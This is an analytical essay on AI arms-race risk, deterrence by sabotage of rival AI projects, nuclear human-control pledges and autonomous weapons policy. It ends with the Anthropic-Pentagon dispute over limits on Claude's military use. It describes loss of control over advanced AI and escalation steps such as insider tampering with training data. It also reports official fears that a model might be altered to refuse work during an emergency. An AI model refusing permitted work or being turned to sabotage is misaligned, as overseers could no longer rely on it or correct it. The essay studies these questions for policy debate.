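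Taking a 1 percent chance seriously is sensible, but treating it as a certainty exaggerates the danger a hundredfold without changing the harm from the response. If an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths. Under the doctrine, a war that prevented the attack but killed 20,000 people would seem to save 80,000 lives, but on average it would cause 19,000 more deaths than it prevented. In Iraq, American inspectors later found no stockpiles of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the war killed well over 100,000 people.

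The doctrine also works only if officials apply it to one side of the decision. An invasion, too, has at least a 1 percent chance of ending in disaster. If officials had to treat that disaster as certain, they would face Sunstein's problem again.

### The case for keeping a lead in AI

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this recommendation in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They also quote President Trump's claims, reported by the press in September 2026, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would continue to do so.

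Slogans like these leave out most of the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct it from four assumptions:

1. Engineers can build AGI, or something similarly powerful, soon.
2. A state that controls it while its rivals have nothing comparable gains a decisive advantage.
3. National security depends on which state gets that advantage.
4. Some other state is already racing or probably will.

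The strongest version of the argument adds that a lead makes the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. A country 12 months ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous fault and still finish first, while a country one month ahead cannot. The leader could then use its strong position to negotiate international safety rules. Researchers may also need to study advanced systems to learn how to control them, in which case slowing down would delay safety research too. If all this is right, keeping a lead reduces both dangers.

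This is a serious argument, particularly for a country that already has a lead and faces a less careful rival. But the lead makes anyone safer only if the government is willing to give up some of it to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligent AI would do what people intend. They also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States build superintelligent AI first without attacking, and then to accept American terms or lose a confrontation. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

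A lead may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level cybersecurity scale on which a developer needs level 5 to stop the best-equipped state hackers. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025. A rival that can copy the finished model from a company's computers may lose very little by being a year behind.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues respond to the case for racing by pointing out three dangers. The most obvious is that the country that starts the race may lose it. At most one side can win, and that may be the rival, which might have made much less effort if it had not been provoked.

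A race could also start a war. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles and aircraft, so two governments could reach different conclusions about who is stronger, and both could enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which adds to the risk of a conflict there. A race would encourage states to automate more of their nuclear decisions, and fear of losing their second-strike forces could make them quicker to fire.

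Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries the danger of losing control over the technology itself. A race leaves developers less time to work out how to make advanced AI do what they intend. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and tempts developers to loosen restrictions that slow them down. The outcome may also depend on the least cautious participant. If each of five states has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will go ahead with it.

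All three dangers make racing harder to justify. In an invented example, a rival's dominance does 1 unit of harm, a war 5 and a loss of control 10. Reducing the chance of dominance by 20 percentage points prevents 0.2 units of expected harm. If the race raises the chance of war by 1 point, it adds 0.05 units. Racing then reduces expected harm overall only if it raises the chance of losing control by less than 1.5 points. If the rival speeds up in response and the reduction shrinks to 5 points, the added risk of war alone cancels the whole gain.

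#### Is China racing?

The case for racing is weakest if the rival isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American actors have constructed almost the entire story that China is racing. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to be sold to China under certain conditions.

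They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The missile gap is a good example, because the highest estimate came from the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers. However, public behavior is weak evidence about a secret program, and the CIA's mistake in 1949 is a reason not to be too reassured.

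#### Would restraint change what the rival does?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show what follows if China is not yet committed to racing. The table gives one state's payoffs. The first number in each cell is the value that supporters of racing might assign, and the second is the value that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign after accounting for the dangers and the chance that the winner gains no decisive advantage.

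| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, then 3 | 0, then 0 |
| **State races** | 4, then 3 | 2, then 1 |

With the first set of numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 2, although each could have had 3. With the second set, racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. So racing is never worse, as long as the rival's decision does not depend on the state's own.

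The case for restraint therefore depends on how much a state's choice affects its rival. The paper's numbers are only a ranking, but treating them as real payoffs shows roughly how much influence is necessary. If racing makes the rival certain to race, a state that races gets 1. If it holds back, its expected payoff is 3 times the chance that the rival also holds back, so restraint is better if that chance is above one in three. In Gan's model of three laboratories, one laboratory's restraint led the others to slow down, but only partly.

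Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that restraint would make a rival substantially less likely to race, and that cooperation would bring further benefits. They leave open what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever it does. They acknowledge that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would lower the payoff when both states race to below 1 and perhaps below 0.

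### Threatening to sabotage the other side

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the prospect of sabotage could also stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites could easily spot it and China would not wait for it to finish. A rival would have reason to stop the project whether it expected the Americans to succeed or to lose control. In their view, states that understand this will expect sabotage and will not try for a monopoly.

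They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because both would be destroyed. A state could escalate in several steps:

1. It spies on the rival's project.
2. It sabotages the project secretly, for example by paying an insider to tamper with the training data.
3. It openly uses a cyberattack against the cooling or power supply of a data center.
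4. It attacks the data center with missiles or other weapons.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper describes MAIM as the default, meaning states are already in this position whether or not they sign a treaty. No state can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the threat from leading to war, states should make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

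Detection is a major weakness of MAIM. During the Cold War, inspectors could measure neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, which treats MAIM as a form of arms control, points out that AI has no comparable physical test. Suppose one of a rival's 100 large data centers is secretly training a dangerous system. If analysts would recognize it 95 percent of the time but would also wrongly suspect 5 percent of the others, a suspected data center would have only about a 16 percent chance of being the right one. Better algorithms and training spread over many sites would make the search even harder.

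The threshold for sabotage is also unclear. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognize, but companies improve AI step by step, and states may disagree about which step makes a project intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count defining such thresholds among the hard, open-ended problems of deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat works only if every important government believes in it. It won't deter a leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction, because he will not expect an attack on his data centers.

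The most serious objection is about escalation. If developers learn to protect their projects from spies and hackers, rivals can only threaten a military attack, and that threat may not be credible because the most advanced projects are in countries with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over an activity that looks harmless, although they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the claim that states resort to sabotage by default.

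Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study because it could give safety research more time. They don't know whether it would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than a race would. They expect deterrence to work only temporarily, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers make the same progress without enormous data centers.

Some measures would reduce the risk of disaster without giving a rival an advantage. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that make unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon harder. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for controlling advanced AI in the same way, since no state benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. A government could support this whether it was more afraid of an accident or of falling behind. It would still have to watch for the risk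 compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe and check that a shared method did not also make the rival's weapons more effective.

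## What have nuclear-armed states agreed about AI?

Since 2022, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have broadly said that a person should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Governments that compete over AI can still agree on this because no state gains if a rival's software starts a war by mistake. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, quotes the seven states' statements and includes none from Israel or North Korea. None of these promises is a treaty, and the states have not defined the main terms.

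### Three allies in 2022

In 2021, an American commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommended that the major powers affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked at the White House that year, suggested such a statement to the Defense Department. He told ChinaTalk that officials there found the idea strange and asked why anyone would let AI make that decision. He thinks the statement got into the government's review of nuclear policy more or less because officials had bigger things to argue about.

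Britain was the first to publish its promise, in its defense AI strategy of June 2022. The strategy left room for AI in Britain's strategic systems but said that Britain would always maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons".

In August 2022, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognizes five states as nuclear powers and commits the other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The three governments promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The United States used almost the same words in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, but promised to keep a human "in the loop".

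This is the broadest commitment that any nuclear-armed state has made, because "informing" a decision could include the warnings and advice that reach a president. But it requires only that people be involved, and an officer who forwards a computer's assessment without questioning it would count as involved. It also doesn't say which actions are critical. As Shanahan points out, the joint paper never mentions AI, so readers have to apply its general promise to AI themselves.

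A posture review binds a government only until a president replaces it, but this one's commitment has lasted so far. In its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions.

Attempts to spread the wording to other countries have had mixed results. The State Department included it in a draft political declaration on military AI, but according to Shanahan, the published version contains no reference to nuclear weapons. The wording appeared again in the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The Arms Control Association lists Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States as the nuclear-armed states that endorsed the blueprint.

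### One sentence from Biden and Xi

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had worked for about two years to get China to say this. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the result an agreement. The two governments had put the same sentence into their separate accounts of the meeting, which he considered a success by the standards of US-China arms control.

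The sentence is narrower than the allied promise of 2022 because it covers the decision but not the information behind it or the steps that carry it out. The two leaders also did not define human control or set up a way to discuss what it requires. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 adds that people must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that relevant weapons systems must remain under human control to prevent unauthorized actions. A government could meet the responsibility requirement by naming an official to be held accountable afterwards.

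### What Congress added

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the existing principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". Unlike the Nuclear Posture Review, the act can't be rewritten by a president alone. But it binds only the United States, and its "should not" is weaker than a prohibition.

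The principle also covers what happens after the president decides, when someone must still turn a key or transmit a code. Crews who carried out the order by hand would fully comply with the principle even if a faulty program had convinced the president that missiles were on their way.

The other nuclear-armed states have used their own wording. The table's last column shows whether each statement also mentions the information that leaders rely on.

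| State | Wording | Mentions information? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing decisions (2026) | Yes |
| Britain | "Human political control" at all times (2022) | Yes, in the joint paper |
| France | Refers back to the joint paper of 2022 (2026) | Yes |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" (2026, unofficial translation) | No |
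| China | Human control over the decision (2024) | No |
| India | Decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | Yes, by endorsing the blueprint |
| Israel, North Korea | None in the factsheet | – |

### The vote at the United Nations

In 2025, Mexico tried to turn these separate statements into a common standard. It began consultations in July and submitted a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

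The resolution has four operative paragraphs. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, including any part that contains AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will "not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain how they carry them out. It called for work on common understandings and confidence-building measures. It also put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which opened in September 2026.

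The demand covers much more than the launch decision, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. Even the request for information is voluntary and applies only "without prejudice to national security". Mexico's representative reassured the other delegations that the text created no new process or mechanism and would cost nothing.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the opponents were Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United States, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Six voted against it, and the other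 three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

Russia explained its vote in the First Committee, where the Assembly debates disarmament. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), the Russian representative said that AI in nuclear systems should not be separated from the wider question of strategic stability, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion of it. He also called the resolution premature because countries do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means.

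India abstained for partly similar reasons, according to the transcript of the *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Its representative repeated that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But India also said that the subject needed more discussion, that AI could improve command systems as well, and that the Assembly should not stigmatize a whole technology. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons and depends on American ones for protection, also abstained and wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

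The American reasons are less clear. The US representative's speeches on 30 October and 3 November discussed other nuclear resolutions but did not mention this one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the vote to the Trump administration's general hostility to international rules on AI. Its best evidence is an American warning about "a global governance regime", but that warning was about a different resolution, on military AI in general.

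The vote on the general resolution suggests that even governments that accept UN discussion of military AI objected to something in the nuclear resolution. Only five states voted against the general resolution and five abstained. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan were in neither group, yet none of them supported the nuclear resolution. The most likely reason is its scope. Britain and France had promised human involvement in critical actions, and China had promised it in the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Assembly demanded control and oversight of entire command systems. The five governments may also have disliked other countries telling them how to run those systems.

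Some supporters thought the text too weak. Egypt's representative regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original draft to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back". The concessions seem to have gained Mexico very little, since no nuclear-armed state voted yes. Switzerland voted in favor but complained that the text did not explain what human control requires for nuclear weapons or how the follow-up work should proceed.

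### The talks of 2026

The 2026 NPT review conference gave the five recognized nuclear powers a chance to agree on common wording. The American, French and Russian national reports all addressed human control. But the conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so these remained separate national statements. In July, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control.

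In September, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the American government announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. The channel could help contain an accident. If an American AI agent broke into a network that carried Chinese nuclear warnings, officials in Washington could tell Beijing at once that nobody had ordered it, though the Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe them. The channel would not limit what either country connects to its nuclear forces.

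On 19 November, Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. Their joint text, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, one of which concerns nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration doesn't mention AI, although Biden and Xi had already agreed on a sentence about it that the three leaders could have used.

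The promised dialogue has no timetable either. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that Putin said the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. AI was a source of tension at the summit, but the dispute was about Chinese access to Nvidia's chips.

A dialogue on nuclear risks could still address human control. Conditions for it are poor, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February. China also sees little reason to accept limits. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), it has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each believed to have more than 5,000. A promise about AI would at least avoid the dispute over warhead numbers, since no country would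 have to give any up.

Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control over them. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure such control, and warned about AI in warning systems as well as in command. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

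### Why this promise was easy to make

The American defense officials who reacted with puzzlement in 2021 had no plan to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so promising not to do so took nothing away from them. Horowitz argues that leaders and commanders have their own reasons to keep control. States can agree to a ban most easily when none of them wants to do what it prohibits.

A government also loses little if its rival cheats. Suppose the United States keeps a human in its launch decision and China secretly does not. China's system might fire a few minutes sooner, but enough American submarines would survive to retaliate. The United States would face a greater risk of an accidental Chinese launch, but removing its own officers from the decision would not reduce that risk. In game-theory models of arms races, a state that takes precautions may lose the prize to a rival that skips them. A state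 wins no comparable prize by letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, so a promise that nobody can check may still hold.

A computer that starts a nuclear war is also easy to imagine. Vaddi mentioned the films *Terminator 2* and *WarGames* when he described how people came to worry about it. The availability heuristic that Sunstein describes probably helped produce a sensible precaution in this case. But few people have seen a film about a program that slightly overestimates the probability of an attack, and governments have promised much less about that danger.

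The value of the promise depends on how much it reduces the probability of war. In an invented example, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people, which amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year. If one-twentieth of this risk comes from machines that could launch without a human decision, a promise that everyone kept would save 500 expected lives a year. That is a large benefit from one sentence in a communiqué, but the other 9,500 expected deaths a year would remain.

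The promise would matter more if it restrained a state that was tempted to automate. Such a state would probably fear losing its leaders or its weapons in a first strike, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter. Making the promise would mean giving up a safeguard against that loss, which may be why such states have made the weakest commitments. North Korea has made no such promise and voted against the UN resolution. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, says only that human judgment plays a decisive role.

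### Why nobody outside can check

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have no shared definitions of "human control", "meaningful human control", "human in the loop" or "human on the loop". This makes promises that use these terms hard to test, because a government would first have to know what another government meant by them. The US Defense Department has its own definitions: a human is in the loop if the weapon needs a person to select and authorize its targets, and on the loop if the weapon acts by itself but a person can stop it.

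Perimeter shows why the difference matters. Under the early plan that the Soviet authorities rejected, the system would have launched the command rockets unless somebody stopped it in time, so a human would have been on the loop. Soviet leaders could still have claimed to control the decision, because they would have switched the system on and could have switched it off. The sentence from Biden and Xi does not exclude this interpretation of control.

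Russia and India are therefore right that the terms are unclear. However, Russia has also opposed using "meaningful human control" and several related terms in international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. If governments refuse to discuss a standard until its terms are defined, but do not meet to define them, the lack of clarity becomes an excuse.

Better definitions would not solve the problem of inspection. Suppose foreign inspectors visit a command post and find an officer at a screen with a single button. The software might send the launch order only if he presses the button, or it might send the order after two minutes unless he presses it. The room would look the same either way, and an engineer could install the other version after the inspectors left. As with a secretly trained AI system, no physical test like the neutron measurements of the Cold War could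 tell the two versions apart.

To be certain, the inspectors would have to read the code on the computers actually in use, trace every connection and come back after every update. They would then know how launch orders travel and where an attacker could interrupt them. No nuclear-armed state would show a rival this, because the rival could use it to plan a strike that stopped the order to retaliate. Even a complete inspection would not show whether the officer thinks before pressing the button.

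Spies might find evidence of a rival's cheating, but a government could seldom publish it without exposing its source. Even a public admission might be false. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state may gain by pretending that its nuclear response is automatic, so it could keep its promise in secret while hinting that it had broken it.

Domestic checks are more realistic. Congress has now written the principle into law and can ask generals who testify before it how the armed forces apply it. An officer who objects to a new system can also cite a published policy. These checks give the American promise some force at home, but they hardly reassure China, which must trust American institutions to carry them out. China and Russia have no comparable public oversight.

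### What a promise about the launch leaves out

AI could influence a nuclear decision even if every government kept its word. In a hypothetical alarm, one AI program classifies a heat signal as a missile launch. Another combines the signal with radar data and troop movements and estimates a 90 percent chance of an attack, and a third drafts three options for a response. Officers read each result and pass it on. Within the eight minutes available, the president chooses an option and gives the order, and crews carry it out by hand.

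Biden and Xi asked only that a human make the decision, and a human did. Crews took positive action to execute it, which satisfied the principle in the American law. People took part in every action that informed the president, as the three allies promised in 2022. Officers supervised each program, so a government could claim to have met the Assembly's demand for control and oversight. Yet if the first program had mistaken sunlight for a rocket, that error might have led the president to start a nuclear war.

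This gap is partly deliberate. McGuire, who pushed for the American promise, never wanted it to become a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, and India also pointed to AI's possible benefits when it abstained. They may well be right, so a total ban would be hard to defend even if somebody could enforce it.

A state that gave up AI in early warning might detect a real attack later than a rival that kept it, so it has more reason to worry about cheating than it does with pledges on launch. Governments have therefore promised the most where they give up the least, and have avoided firm limits on the uses they want. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". The association campaigns for arms control and could be expected to want more, but Shanahan, who ran the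 Pentagon's AI center, has much the same worry. He describes the pledges on launch as encouraging but thinks they distract from the harder problem of false confidence in the information that leaders receive.

He proposes that American leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI (programs that produce text or images, such as ChatGPT) in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants studies of how AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional systems could influence a nuclear decision, ranked from the most likely to the most dangerous effects. Disclosure would let a president ask whether a person had reached the same conclusion without the software, though it would not make the software more reliable. A government could adopt the rule without waiting for its rivals, since it would benefit even if they did not follow.

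## How has the same reasoning shaped decisions on autonomous weapons?

States have promised far less about autonomous weapons than about launching nuclear weapons, mainly because many of them want autonomous weapons. *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, describes drones in the Russia-Ukraine war that use AI to steer themselves during the final approach to a target. These drones can still hit their targets after the enemy has jammed the radio link to the pilot, so armed forces that gave them up would be at a disadvantage every day.

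### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09 has been the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban the weapons or require a person to approve each attack. For some weapons, it may be enough for an officer to choose the area and hours in which the weapon may hunt for enemy radars.

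The directive aims to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to hit. The main rules are:

- **Testing.** Engineers must check the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. If its behavior changes later, for example through further machine learning, they must test it again.
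- **Limits on each attack.** The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator.
- **Senior review.** The undersecretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and one other undersecretary must approve the weapon before formal development starts, and again before the armed forces field it.

Some weapons are exempt from senior review. The most important exemption covers human-supervised defenses that protect bases, ships or vehicles from attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

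These tests are better at finding common failures than rare ones. By the rule of three, 3,000 test attacks without a mistake would show only that the weapon hits the wrong target in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 attacks under conditions like those in the tests.

The department last rewrote the directive in January 2023, and that version was still in force in late February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in its agreement with the Pentagon. A law passed in December 2023 requires the department to tell Congress about any change within 30 days, but the change does not need congressional approval. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new command does not alter the directive, though it may add to the pressure for quick approvals.

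### Two limits on Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory with a deal to work on classified American military networks, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic says the military has used its model, Claude, to analyze intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

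The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. It objected to a supplier setting limits on these uses. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

Relations worsened in January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir, the defense contractor through which the military used Claude, what part the model had played in the raid. A Palantir executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denies that it expressed any concern.

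On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the Pentagon gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept its terms. Officials said that if Anthropic refused, they might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to provide the technology. They also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which would keep its products out of defense work.

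Amodei refused on 26 February. According to a second Fortune report (2026), Anthropic said new contract wording "framed as compromise" came with legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk.

### The missile hypothetical

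Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported for the news site Semafor that the relationship had already reached a breaking point over a hypothetical missile attack. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, had asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its rule on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack.

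The Washington Post's version differs in that it involves an intercontinental ballistic missile and dates the meeting to January instead of early December. A defense official summed up Amodei's answer as an offer to take a call and work something out.

Anthropic called these accounts "patently false". Its spokesman told Semafor that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed Claude to support missile defense. Both accounts of Amodei's answer came from unnamed people on the government's side, so outsiders cannot tell what he said.

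Even if he did give that answer, the exchange is a poor argument for removing every limit. A contract can settle the question years in advance, as Anthropic says it offered to do, so that nobody has to telephone a supplier during a missile attack. The Pentagon's own directive handles the problem similarly, with an exception for supervised defenses against sudden attacks. Militaries are also unlikely to use a general language model to aim interceptors, because existing missile defenses rely on specialized software that reacts much faster.

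A better argument for the Pentagon's position is that nobody will have foreseen some emergencies, so a list of exceptions won't cover them. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Semafor.

The size of this danger depends on several probabilities. In an invented example, an unforeseen emergency has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year, Claude has a 1 in 100 chance of being the only tool that could help, and the contract has a 1 in 10 chance of interfering with its use. The chance of all three is 1 in 100,000 per year. If the failure led to 100,000 deaths, the expected loss would be one life a year.

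The Pentagon can reduce the second probability by keeping another supplier ready, without changing Anthropic's terms, and it was already doing so. Officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems.

Amodei called the government's two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. They are less contradictory than they sound, since losing a tool is most dangerous when everyone depends on it. Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* that defense leaders were alarmed to realize how indispensable Anthropic was. But by removing Claude, the department guaranteed that it would lose access, though it could at least choose when.

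### Are current models too unreliable?

Amodei argued that today's AI systems are too unreliable to run autonomous weapons without endangering troops and civilians. Much of this argument concerns ordinary mistakes, which can matter even when they are neither rare nor enormous. But software also creates a tail risk, because every copy of a program has the same faults.

Suppose an armed force sends 10,000 drones on each operation, and each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. If their errors are independent, about ten drones will attack the wrong target in each operation. If the errors come from a shared fault that affects every drone in one operation out of 1,000, the average is still ten per operation, but there would usually be many operations with no errors and then one in which all 10,000 drones err. Soldiers also make mistakes, but thousands of them rarely make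 the same mistake at the same time.

This argument supports a limit only while the models are unreliable. It also doesn't explain why a company should judge their reliability. The department has far more experience testing weapons, and its directive already requires realistic tests and a senior review. If officials follow the directive, a ban in the contract may add little safety.

On the other hand, the department wrote the directive itself and can waive the review or rewrite the rules, whereas it could not change a contract without Anthropic's agreement. If the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, as Parnell said, the limit would have restricted it little in the near term. Each side was mostly arguing about what the other might do later. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons in the Biden administration, told the Post that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic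 to be a reliable vendor, and that Anthropic worried about misuse.

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon published an estimate of the risk it feared. Anthropic could point to the possibility of a weapon attacking the wrong people, and the Pentagon to that of a tool refusing to work during an attack. Opposing fears like these also arise in an arms race. Anthropic's offer to allow missile defense was the most useful step because it addressed the Pentagon's worst case and kept the limit for other uses.

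### Two courts and two laws

AP (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had sued to undo the designation. The government had relied on two different laws, and the cases ended differently.

One law defines a supply chain risk mainly as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a government system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under this law was unlawful. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it.

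The other law is broader. It covers anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national security work. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the law applied to its actions regardless of motive.

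Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. A commander who knows a tool's limits in advance can arrange for a substitute, which is harder to do when sabotage comes as a surprise.

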